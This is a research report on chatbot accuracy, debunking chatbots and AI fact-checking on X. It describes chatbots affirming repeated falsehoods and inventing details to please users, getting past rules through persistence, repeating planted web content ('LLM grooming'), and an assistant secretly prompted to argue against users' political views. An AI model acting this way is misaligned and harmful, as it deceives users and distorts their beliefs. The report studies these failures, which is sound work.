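| McQue | Voting logistics | An error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
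| | | Wrong or outdated information | 13.9% |
| Axios | False claims in the news, 2025 | Repeating false information | 35% |

Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test by the company Forum AI in which four chatbots failed 90 percent of election questions on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. About 36 percent of the answers contained a factual error, so most of the failures came from judgements about balance and sourcing alone, on which reasonable graders may disagree.

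An answer can also be accurate but incomplete. The States United Democracy Center, a nonprofit that works on elections, tested how ChatGPT and Google's AI answer voters' questions. CyberScoop reports that follow-up tests in 2026 found no errors, but ChatGPT's lists of candidates were incomplete 88.9 percent of the time. A voter who relied on such a list might never learn that a candidate was running. In February 2026, while testing was under way, Google's AI began replacing written summaries with lists of links, according to States United's *AI and Elections*. These lists contain fewer statements that could be wrong, but users have to find the answer themselves.

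A chatbot's accuracy depends heavily on the questions it is asked. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, every model rejected all eleven well-known myths it was tested on. Scientists have rebutted those myths for years, so the training data contains plenty of good answers. Voting rules are harder because, as ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) points out, they differ between states and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. An old deadline may look reliable because it is on an official page that nobody has updated.

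Recent claims are harder for a similar reason. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and colleagues tested models on false narratives that had received little credible coverage. According to Abu-Fadel, the models rejected 93 percent of narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76 percent of the others. Some of this gap may be because fact-checkers choose claims that are easier to disprove or that other journalists have also covered. Even so, the gap suggests that a chatbot's accuracy depends heavily on whether someone has already researched the claim.

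Prompt wording probably explains part of the gap between NewsGuard's 35 percent in 2025 and the results of the test it ran with NPR a year later. NewsGuard's regular audit uses neutral, leading and malicious prompts, with the malicious ones written as if by someone trying to produce misinformation. The NPR test had no malicious prompts. The models were also a year newer, but because the prompts differed, the gap doesn't measure how much the models improved.

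### Giving way to the user

Most audits test each question once, but people argue with chatbots. Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona took 100 false statements, such as that a square has five sides, and repeated each one up to 50 times in a single conversation. ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026) reports that, across 5,000 replies from each of seven models, the share affirming the falsehood ranged from 0.08 percent (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 12.3 percent (GPT-3.5).

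GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the 100 statements the first time, but by the fiftieth repetition it affirmed 18 of them. Some models switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same statement. Kelley said in *Study*, the university's account of the research, that all seven models were weaker on obscure topics. These models were old by 2026, and people rarely repeat a sentence 50 times, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. The experiment does show that a model that answers correctly once may not do so the next time.

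A newer experiment helps explain why repetition works. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), AI agents scheduled meetings through shared message boards while hostile agents falsely claimed that one participant was travelling all week. The researchers took 220 cases in which an agent had accepted the claim and asked the agent again. With the whole conversation in view, the agents gave the false answer 58 percent of the time. Removing the most important message reduced this only to 50 percent, because other messages repeated the same claim. Using an automated method to find and remove all the messages that supported the false answer reduced it to 2 percent, while removing the same number at random reduced it only to 41 percent.

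The agents could apparently still answer correctly, but they were relying on text that remained in the conversation. This suggests that a user who has argued with a chatbot for a long time may get a more accurate answer by asking again in a new conversation. In the Arizona study, four of the seven models corrected all their earlier errors when shown them in a new conversation, although there were few errors to correct.

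Sycophancy makes this problem worse. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) cites several studies in which models went along with misleading statements they had the knowledge to contradict. Developers train models partly on people's judgements of which answers are better, and people often like to hear that they are right. Participants in the bunking experiments, for example, gave higher ratings to the AI that argued for the theory they found partly believable. Optimising a chatbot for such ratings risks making it less accurate.

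Models sometimes invent details to go along with the user. QOSHE's *You can persuade AI models to accept falsehoods as truth, study shows* (2026) recounts how a researcher asked ChatGPT about a reference to Hitler in the film *Good Will Hunting*, and ChatGPT confidently described a scene that doesn't exist. The researcher's group then tested five leading models on other nonexistent scenes and found that they could stand by such falsehoods even when challenged with facts.

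Models don't agree with everything users say. In the study of vaccine myths, the researchers wrote some questions as a convinced believer would, and every model still rejected the myths. The models' answers to these questions were harder to read, which is a drawback if believers most need them. Sycophancy seems to be a greater danger when a model has little information of its own, as with an obscure film scene or a rumour that began yesterday.

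Users can also get chatbots to break their developers' rules by persisting. In a separate test before the midterms, NPR asked five chatbots which candidates to vote for in New York. All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, often including a remark that the user was "in a hurry", four listed candidates who matched the user's stated politics. OpenAI said a test designed to draw out a particular response does not represent how most voters use ChatGPT.

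### Pages written for AI to find

Chatbots learn from the web and search it, so people can try to mislead chatbot users by publishing web pages. The Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of websites, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network aims more to influence what chatbots write than to persuade readers directly. Researchers call this tactic LLM grooming. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites a NewsGuard audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false narratives in about a third of their responses.

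The NPR test is more reassuring. The AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as ordinary search results did, so replacing a search engine with a chatbot did not clearly expose users to more of it. Claude cited these sources more often when it failed to debunk a narrative than when it succeeded. The sources may have misled Claude, or some narratives may have had little reliable coverage, leaving Claude with more state media to cite and less evidence against those narratives.

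ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, calls subjects with little authoritative information "data voids". A few planted pages can dominate the results on these subjects. Wack's research found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. A single person can exploit a data void. In *The AI Slop Loop*, Ray describes publishing an AI-written blog post in January 2026 about a Google update that never happened, to test whether Google's AI Overviews would present it as fact. Ray already knew about the problem but still found the results alarming.

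Planted misinformation is more likely to fool a chatbot when it looks official. Genetic Literacy Project's *AI regularly passes on misinformation* (2026) describes a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* that tested 20 models on false medical information. The models accepted mistakes in realistic hospital discharge notes more often than mistakes in social media conversations. Preferring professional-looking sources is generally sensible, but it gives propagandists a reason to imitate them.

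Some of this material is domestic and legal. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes two news researchers who found that leading chatbots cite partisan websites as if they were neutral news. NPR also reported that political campaigns write content hoping that chatbots will repeat it. Such pages can mislead readers even when every statement on them is true.

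### Giving the model checked evidence

The best-measured way to make chatbots more accurate is to control the text they are given. Matthew DeVerna of Stanford University and colleagues tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated over 18 years. Each model predicted which of six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", the fact-checkers had chosen.

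Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* gives the results as macro F1, a score from 0 to 1. For each label, precision is the share of the model's uses of the label that were correct, and recall is the share of claims with that label that the model identified. The two combine as follows:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average F1 score across the six labels. If all six were equally common, random guessing would score about 0.17. The models scored between roughly 0.1 and 0.3 when they relied only on what they had learned in training, so some did no better than guessing. The test was harsh because rating a "Half True" claim "Mostly True" counted as an error, just as rating it "Pants on Fire" did.

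Letting models reason at length before answering raised their scores by only 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's models rarely found relevant pages. The researchers also built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave each model the most relevant summaries along with the claim. The best combination scored 0.90, compared with 0.27 without the summaries.

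The summaries came from the same organisation whose ratings the models had to predict, so the result shows that models can find and apply a judgement experts have already made. Most of the claims were also old, so it doesn't show that models can judge new ones. Building such a database for every subject would be a huge task, because somebody would have to check the facts, resolve conflicts between sources and keep everything up to date.

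Voting rules suit this approach because officials publish a correct answer for every place. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI tools for elections should ideally use a curated, verified database instead of the whole web. OpenAI has adopted part of this idea, announcing in October 2026 in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT now draws on information about registration, deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles it with state and local officials. The voting audit's error rate of one in ten for ChatGPT comes from data collected that same month, so it does not reliably measure the new system's accuracy.

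### Better sources, caveats and honesty rules

Where no curated database exists, developers can steer the model towards more reliable websites. Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in Google's AI Overviews were more credible on average than those on the first page of ordinary results. But the cited pages didn't support 11 percent of the claims, and a source's credibility had little to do with whether the claims matched it. Choosing better sources makes a model less likely to repeat a planted story, but developers still need a separate check for what the model adds or distorts. Developers can also filter the training data. The makers of TildeOpen removed Russian state propaganda this way, partly because Russian law suppresses the reporting that would contradict it.

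Fact-checkers can make chatbots more accurate without help from developers by publishing corrections that the chatbots can find. Wack's comparison suggests a benefit of up to 17 percentage points, and Full Fact's experience shows that it can appear within days. A correction published in one language can also inform answers in another. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR about a chatbot that answered him in English using a debunking that existed only in Turkish.

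Stating uncertainty should help when the evidence is thin, but the audits don't measure how much it improves users' beliefs. The caveat's position in the answer probably matters. Wack doubted the value of one that readers reach only after scrolling through several repetitions of the falsehood, as in Meta AI's answer about the soldiers. ChatGPT handled a similar problem better when NPR asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, pointing out that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and not from audited data.

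Chatbots often fail to say where and when a rule applies. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. None repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive civic questions. But several presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, and some presented outdated information as current. A short note with the place and date would have prevented many of these errors.

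Developers have written some of these principles into their published rules. In its current Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI tells the assistant to "focus on evidence-based information from reliable sources" and to emphasise positions "with the strongest scientific support". Anthropic similarly encourages Claude, in its published system prompt, to discuss topics factually and objectively. Outsiders can judge a chatbot's answers against these rules, but the audits can't isolate the rules' effect because developers change the rules, the models and the search systems together. The clearest evidence that a rule can help comes from the bunking experiments, where an instruction to argue truthfully cut GPT-4o's false claims by about three-quarters.

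A rule about reliable sources is also hard to apply when there are none. In the first hours after an attack, or in a county whose election office has not updated its website, the model may find only rumours and old pages. To follow the Model Spec, it must then tell the user that the answer is not yet known, even though a user in a hurry may prefer a chatbot that guesses.

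## How many people would have the conversation

Outside a trial, believers have to come across a debunking chatbot and choose to use it. In the few cases researchers have measured, at most about one person in a hundred did so, unless someone they knew asked them to.

### The arithmetic of reach

The change in a population's average belief is the product of four numbers:

average change = share offered the conversation × take-up × effect per conversation × share of the effect that lasts

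Suppose, using invented figures, that an operator offers a chatbot to 20 percent of the people who believe a theory, and one in ten accepts. Then 2 percent of believers have the conversation. If it lowers their belief by 12 points, roughly the drop in the debunking trials, and none of the effect fades, the average among all believers falls by 0.24 points (0.02 × 12). If half the effect fades, the average falls by 0.12 points. To lower the average by one point without any fading, about 8 percent of all believers would have to talk to the chatbot.

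Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, make a similar distinction, taken from the political scientist John Zaller. A person must receive a message before accepting it. They point out that nearly all research on AI persuasion measures acceptance among people who have already received the message.

The effect in the formula has to be the effect on people who choose to have the conversation, and they are not a random sample of believers. In the second experiment in *Just the facts*, belief fell by 9.8 points among people who called their theory very important to their worldview and by 14.7 points among everyone else. Suppose that 1 percent of the committed believers and 3 percent of the others accept an offer to talk. Average belief then falls by about 0.1 points among the committed and 0.44 points among the others.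 The average falls about 4.5 times as far among the others because the conversation works 1.5 times as well on them and they are three times as likely to have it.

How much of the effect lasts is uncertain and varies with the subject. Costello and colleagues found no significant fading over two months in their first trial, but only about half the effect on antisemitic theories remained after one month. Effects on policy attitudes seem to fade further. Chen and colleagues had a chatbot argue that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents, and 57 percent of its effect remained after five weeks. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed up with 2,782 people five to ten months after they had discussed British political issues, and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based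 dialogue*). If the effect of debunking faded that much, the 0.24 points in the example would shrink to less than 0.04.

Correcting one false belief also doesn't necessarily teach people to spot the next. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) tested a fact-checking chatbot on about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore, using real photographs with false captions. The chatbot slightly improved people's ability to tell true captions from false ones, by about 0.1 standard deviations. A week later, when participants judged captions without help, the advantage had gone, and chatbot users had declined relative to the control group. People may therefore have to keep using a chatbot to keep the benefit, which makes take-up even more important.

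### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

The most detailed evidence on persuasion in everyday use comes from a field experiment on a political subject, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot platform with web search, voice conversations and a daily news digest, which the 3,160 participants could use for whatever they liked. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it before the researchers randomly divided them into three groups.

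For the next eight weeks, the assistant quietly argued against 1,422 participants' views on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Its system prompt instructed it to raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. A control group of 1,106 people used the same assistant without this instruction. The other 632 also used the ordinary assistant, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

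Velez and colleagues chose basic income to give the hidden arguments a good chance. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it is relevant to everyday conversations about jobs, money and AI. They also paid participants $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations.

| Shift towards the side the AI argued | Hidden arguments over eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Overall attitude to basic income | 0.034 SD (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
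| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Position on a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

*Figures in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals.*

One open conversation therefore had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of hidden arguments. The comparison is unusually informative because both figures come from the same people answering the same questions. But the open conversation had a timing advantage, because participants answered the questions immediately afterwards, while some had last come across a hidden argument weeks before.

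Much of the difference came from how rarely the subject arose. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the hidden-persuasion group to encounter it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then gave all participants an economics story in the news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60 percent of the group had had at least one conversation that mentioned basic income. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks. The assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations.

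### Dividing by exposure

The average of 0.034 SD includes people who never saw a hidden argument. To estimate the effect on those who did, Velez and colleagues divided this average by the increase in exposure. The instruction raised by 51 percentage points the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. This increase is lower than the 60 percent above mainly because it leaves out conversations that mentioned basic income without arguing that side.

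effect on those exposed = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

The researchers' own figure is 0.068 (confidence interval 0 to 0.136), which is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. If exposure had been the only problem, the hidden arguments would have produced an average effect of about 0.18 SD (0.51 × 0.36), five times what they observed.

The division depends on two assumptions. The first is that the instruction changed people's views only through conversations in which the assistant argued its side. This assumption would be wrong if other mentions of basic income also had an effect, which is possible because the assistant often acknowledged the policy's benefits before criticising it. The second is that the instruction made nobody less likely to have such a conversation, which seems safe. The result applies only to people who had such a conversation because of the instruction.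 Those who never discussed money or work with the assistant might have responded differently.

The hidden arguments were probably also too brief to do much. The chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 words in the open conversation. Hearing more of these arguments didn't seem to help either. Participants whose earlier conversations had suggested the most openings for them heard more than twice as many as those with the fewest, but their views changed no more than the others' did.

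An earlier test on the same platform suggests that people have to be discussing a subject with an assistant for it to shift their attitudes. During the four weeks of preparation, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had secret instructions either to favour social media or to give a balanced view. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 SD, and 0.101 SD remained three weeks later. The effect was about five times that of the hidden instructions on basic income, and the main difference was that participants were already discussing social media.

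### What carries over to debunking

Debunking also depends on the subject coming up, because an assistant can't correct a belief that its user never mentions. People seldom use chatbots to discuss public affairs. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for one week in September 2026, when elections and voting accounted for about 0.5 percent of US conversations with Claude. Politics, public policy and social issues together made up less than 6 percent. The field experiment did not measure the equivalent figure for conspiracy theories, which would be the share of believers who bring up their theory with a chatbot in, say, a year.

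The size of the effect is less likely to carry over. Evidence can do more to settle whether the moon landing happened than whether to support basic income, a policy on which people can reasonably disagree. The assistant also had to hide its purpose, which limited it to a sentence or two, while a debunking chatbot can reply openly and at length. A believer who asks about their own theory raises the subject themselves, so the conversation is more like the open one in the experiment than the hidden ones.

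This makes the chatbots people already use the most promising way to reach believers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, so even a tiny share of those conversations is a large number. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether the moon landing was real doesn't have to be recruited, visit a special website or agree to a debate. The company still needs the chatbot to answer accurately when the user wants a different answer.

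The same scarcity limits an AI meant to mislead people. A company that wanted to spread a false belief through its assistant would also have to wait for the subject to come up or force it into other conversations. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people quickly noticed. Even the restrained assistant in the field experiment seemed slightly more biased to its users than the control version, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

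This protection is incomplete. Velez and colleagues point out that an effect as small as theirs could still matter in a close election, and they tested only a change to the system prompt, not a model trained to persuade. A chatbot designed to mislead could also appeal to believers looking for support. People in the bunking experiments liked the misleading AI better, so more believers could use such a chatbot than an accurate one.

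### Finding believers who will talk

The researchers behind the debunking trials have tried or proposed several ways to bring believers to a dedicated chatbot. Only their public website, debunkbot.com, has much of a record. About 65,000 people had tried it, many after *The New York Times* featured it, according to American University's interview with Costello, *AI DebunkBot Effectively Persuades People from Believing Conspiracy Theories*. The team has since added public versions for climate change and HPV vaccination.

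That is a large number for an academic website but a tiny share of the people who believe conspiracy theories. If half of American adults believe at least one, there are about 130 million believers. Even if all 65,000 visitors had been believers and had lowered their belief by 12 points, the average among all believers would have fallen by 0.006 points. The real figure is lower, because most visitors left without finishing, and those who stayed were mainly highly educated Democrats.

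The website's design may also put believers off. Dollman found its tone slightly antagonistic, since it is called DebunkBot and invites visitors to "test your beliefs against an AI". Visitors may feel that they win by not changing their minds. Costello has suggested a version called "EagleChat" that might appeal to a different audience. Of those who wrote more than a few words, 44 percent had not described a conspiracy theory, according to an AI check.

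Advertisements could reach people who would never look for such a website. Costello and his colleagues have proposed showing them to people who search for terms linked to conspiracy theories, according to Popular Science's *How an AI ‘debunkbot’ can change a conspiracy theorist’s mind* (2024). Search advertisements appear when someone is already thinking about the subject, although some searchers will be sceptics or simply curious.

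The best evidence on how people respond to such advertisements comes from a test on Meta's platforms, where Chen and colleagues invited people to talk to a chatbot about a political issue. Without payment, the advertisements reached 14,523 accounts and led to 650 clicks, but only 55 people typed a message. In a second test, which offered $1 for a conversation, 102 of the 8,253 people who saw the offer typed at least one message and 73 typed at least two.

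| How people heard about it | Number reached | Number who took part | Take-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement, no payment | 14,523 accounts | 55 typed a message | 0.4% |
| Advertisement offering $1 | 8,253 people | 102 typed a message | 1.2% |
| Email about the paid eight-week experiment | 4.97 million voters | 4,423 enrolled | 0.09% |
| Request from a child's class teacher | 1,603 parents | At least 1,054 used the chatbot | 66% |

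These figures are not strictly comparable, because joining a study for several months is a bigger commitment than typing one message, and many voters probably never opened the email. But the share of people who took part varies by a factor of several hundred, while the effects of the debunking conversations differ by a factor of two or three. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly point out that digital content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is, so finding an audience can matter more than improving the argument.

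Money alone would not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues spent about $3.68 per conversation on the unpaid advertisements, including the cost of running the model. But if such an advertisement reached every believer once, with the same take-up and a 12-point effect, average belief would fall by less than 0.05 points. Even this estimate may be too high, because it counts people who typed only one message as having had a conversation. The researchers also suspected that people responded more readily because a university had placed the advertisements.

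Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, which they acknowledge would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Asking less of people might help. In *Just the facts*, a single tailored message from the AI kept most of the effect of a full conversation. A search engine or social media platform could offer such a message without asking anyone to join a debate, although users would still have to explain what they believe and why.

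*Popular Science* reported another proposal, to have the chatbot join online forums where believers gather, but gave no figures on how many forum members would respond. The bot's replies would reach people who had not asked for them, but someone reading a reply to another member would not be getting an answer to their own reasons for believing. Members might also see an uninvited bot as an intruder.

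### When someone they know asks

The teachers in the table took part in a Chinese trial with far higher take-up. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of a chatbot that answered parents' questions about the vaccine, which protects against the virus that causes nearly all cervical cancer. Class teachers recruited parents of girls aged about 12 to 15, and nine in ten of those eligible joined. The researchers randomly assigned 90 classes to receive the chatbot for two weeks and another 90 to receive only the usual information.

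Hou and colleagues confirmed that 81 percent of the parents they analyzed in the chatbot group had used the chatbot. That excludes 309 parents whom they lost track of or whose answers they could not use. Counting everyone assigned to the chatbot lowers the figure to 66 percent, though some of the excluded parents may have used it. Parents typically logged in once, and the median session lasted about three minutes.

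By the end, 7.1 percent of parents in the chatbot group had vaccinated their daughters or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8 percent in the other group. Nearly half of the chatbot group had consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18 percent of the other group. Their scores on a four-point test of recognising false rumours also rose about 0.3 points more than the other group's. Their confidence in the vaccine and willingness to use it did not change significantly more than the other group's. The chatbot may mainly have helped parents who were already willing to act, since about three-quarters had been willing at the start.

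The trial shows that take-up can be high when a trusted person introduces the chatbot and it addresses a decision people already face. Rand has suggested a similar setting, a doctor's office, where a chatbot could address mistaken beliefs about vaccination. But unlike parents deciding about a vaccine, most people who believe historical conspiracy theories, such as that the moon landing was staged, face no decision that would bring them to a doctor or teacher. Many also distrust institutions like the ones that would introduce the chatbot.

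Some schoolteachers already use DebunkBot in lessons on critical thinking, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot uses AI to make belief in conspiracy theories crumble* (2026). A lesson solves the problem of getting people to use the chatbot because the whole class takes part, but many of the students may not believe any of the theories they discuss.

Public health agencies can also put a chatbot in an app that people already use. California's health department did this with Meta during the pandemic, offering COVID-19 information through WhatsApp in English and Spanish. According to the science journalist Claudia López Lloreda, the psychologist Lotte Pummerer is concerned that such services could widen existing gaps in who gets reliable information, because they usually require a smartphone.

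### Would believers trust it?

Robbie Sutton, the psychologist who was struck by how many participants kept their beliefs, doubts that believers would use a debunking chatbot at all. He told Axios that the chatbots would "inevitably become the focus of new conspiracy theories" and scare conspiracy-minded people away. Believers can treat any debunker as part of the plot, which is consistent with his argument.

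Costello and his colleagues reply that the conversations in their trials worked even on people who distrust AI. Costello told Nautilus (*Conspiracy Theorists Can Be Deprogrammed*, 2025) that they also worked when participants thought they were talking to a person, so the effect seems to come from the information and not primarily from trust in AI.

This is a good answer to the claim that distrust makes the conversation useless, but Sutton's objection is mainly about whether people would have the conversation at all. Every distrustful person in the trials had already agreed to take part in a study and stayed to talk to the chatbot. People whose distrust would make them refuse are missing from the data, so the trials can't show how many there are. Costello and his colleagues largely concede this, writing that it is "quite unlikely that all, or even many, entrenched believers" will choose to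 talk to AI chatbots.

Loyalty to other believers could also keep people from having the conversation. Kerem Oktar, a cognitive scientist at Princeton, told *Nautilus* that some beliefs tie people to their families, religions or political groups, and that people lose something personally by giving them up. Someone who expects to lose friends by changing their mind has little reason to start the conversation. Costello thinks a chatbot may have an advantage because people can talk to it privately and without being judged. A believer could explore a doubt with it without admitting that doubt to another person.

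Sutton also argued that the researchers had confused the cure with the cause, Semafor reported. Facts may weaken a conspiracy belief even if a lack of facts did not produce it. If the belief grew out of social or political grievances, those grievances will remain after the conversation and could revive it. The two-month follow-up in the first trial counts against a quick return, but half of the effect in the antisemitism trial disappeared within a month, as would be expected if Sutton is right.

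Researchers could test the objection about distrust by surveying believers about their trust in AI as part of an unrelated study. Some weeks later, they could offer the same people the chatbot without paying them to use it. If those who accepted and those who ignored the offer had trusted AI about equally, distrust would not be what keeps people away.

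## AI fact-checks that users request on X

People on the social media platform X ask an AI to check claims without anyone recruiting or paying them, whereas a debunking website has to attract believers. They reply to a post they doubt with a question such as "@grok is this true?", which prompts Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to respond. Grok searches for news reports and recent posts, then replies publicly. The AI search company Perplexity has an account on X that works the same way.

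In the debunking trials, participants explained a belief in their own words, and the conversations seemed to work because they addressed the participants' reasons for holding it. Users who request fact-checks on X instead ask about somebody else's post and usually get one short verdict, which does not address their reasons for believing or doubting the claim.

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) reports how many English-language fact-checking requests people made to the two bots between February and September 2025. Rand also worked on the debunking trials. The February 2026 version of the paper reported 1,671,841 requests and said that fact-checks made up 7.6 percent of all interactions with the bots. In the latest version, from September 2026, the count is 1,555,275, according to *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026).

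Demand continued into 2026. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests from January and February. These were a 10 percent sample of replies that tagged Grok and used one of four English phrases, such as "is this true", so the full number would be about 480,000, or 8,000 a day. At that rate, Grok receives as many requests in about eight days as DebunkBot has had visitors in total.

### Who asks, and about what

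Most prompts to Grok on X don't ask for a fact-check. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied a random sample of 169,137 prompts and replies from Grok's first three months on X, March to May 2025. They used a language model to sort the prompts by purpose. About 37 percent asked for information, 18 percent asked Grok to verify something, 12.5 percent were part of a debate and 10 percent were jokes. The 18 percent is more than twice the share Renault and colleagues found, probably because the two teams covered different languages and months and defined a fact-check differently.

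In the sample, 77 percent of users called on Grok only once. This figure overstates the share of users who try it once and never return, because someone who asked ten times could easily appear in a random sample only once.

Some requests have no factual answer. In *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million posts from conversations involving Grok and found that people often used it to settle political arguments. One user asked which of three Nigerian politicians a voter should choose on competence, capacity and credibility, and Grok gave Peter Obi "a narrow edge". Professional fact-checkers would normally decline to answer such a question.

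Renault and colleagues found that people who requested fact-checks from Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of Perplexity. Users from both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Users chose which posts to check, so these ratings don't measure the overall accuracy of posts by each party's supporters. But earlier studies that used professional fact-checkers and ordinary raters found the same difference.

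### Who sees the answer

Grok's replies are public, but few people see a typical one. In the sample that Bobek and colleagues studied, X had displayed the median reply 44 times, and it had no likes, reposts or replies. A false post can spread to millions of people while the correction reaches few beyond the person who asked for it, who already had doubts.

A small number of replies get far more likes than the rest. Grok's replies averaged 39 likes in the conversations that Migliarini and colleagues collected, and the average could be that high with a median of zero only if some replies were very popular. However, within the same conversation, Grok's replies received an estimated 8.3 percent fewer likes and 37.5 percent fewer replies than people's did.

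Community Notes, X's correction system, displays a note directly on a post when raters who usually disagree find the note helpful. Few of the posts that people ask Grok about have a displayed note. Bobek and colleagues found that 10 percent of the posts users asked Grok to verify received a note of any kind, and X displayed a note on 2.2 percent. Wack and Warren, who excluded replies, found that the displayed share was 3.3 percent in early 2026.

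Grok is also faster. By early 2026 it typically answered within a minute of a request, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok. But Bobek and colleagues found that requests for verification came a median of six hours after the post, by which time many people may already have seen it.

Grok may be drawing effort away from Community Notes, which is slower. In a working paper described by Indicator, a publication about digital deception, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou projected Community Notes activity forward from the three months before Grok's launch. In the three months after launch, contributors wrote and rated fewer notes than projected, and users requested fewer. Something else may have changed at the same time, so this is only suggestive. Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more requests to Grok were no more or less likely to receive a helpful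 note. This doesn't rule out an effect, because contributors could lose interest in Community Notes as a whole without avoiding the particular posts that people ask Grok about.

### Agreement with fact-checkers

Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers and compared their ratings with the bots'. In the September 2026 version, which covers 188 posts, the model Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3 percent of the time. With so few posts, the 1.4-point gap could easily be chance.

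The February version was less favourable to the bots. On 100 posts, Grok's replies on X agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity's 57.7 percent, both significantly below the 64.0 percent agreement among the fact-checkers. Versions of Grok accessed through the developer interface did not differ significantly from the fact-checkers. Good results for a Grok model tested separately therefore don't guarantee equally good replies on X.

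Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, reports that in the first version of the paper, the bots rated as true 21 to 28 percent of the posts that Community Notes had deemed misleading. Some of these ratings were probably not mistakes, because a post can mislead people with a true claim. Of the displayed notes that Wack and Warren examined on posts Grok had judged true, 37 percent objected to framing, missing context or side details without disputing the central claim.

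Users often have little to help them judge the verdict. Only 30 percent of Grok's answers in Wack and Warren's sample linked to or named a source. Another 60 percent referred vaguely to "reports" or searches, and the rest gave no evidence.

### Wrong answers in a million requests

At this volume, even a low error rate produces many wrong answers. If Grok gives a million verdicts, 20,000 are wrong at a 2 percent error rate and 100,000 at 10 percent.

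Grok's error rate is unknown, and its rate of disagreement with fact-checkers is a poor substitute. Grok-3 disagreed with a fact-checker 42.1 percent of the time. Counting every disagreement as Grok's error would assume that the fact-checker is always right, but the fact-checkers disagreed with each other 40.7 percent of the time.

A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose every post is either true or false, each fact-checker is right with the same probability *p*, and everyone's mistakes are independent. Two fact-checkers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

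*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.593, which gives *p* ≈ 0.72

If *g* is the probability that Grok is right, then Grok and a fact-checker agree with this probability:

*pg* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*) = 0.579, which gives *g* ≈ 0.68

| In a million verdicts, under these assumptions | Number |
|---|---|
| Disagreements between Grok and a fact-checker | 421,000 |
| Wrong verdicts by Grok | About 317,000 |
| Disagreements if Grok were always right | About 284,000 |

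Even a perfect bot would therefore contradict a fact-checker in more than a quarter of cases. The figure of 317,000 is not a good estimate of Grok's actual errors because many posts are partly true. One rater may call such a post true and another misleading without either being badly wrong.

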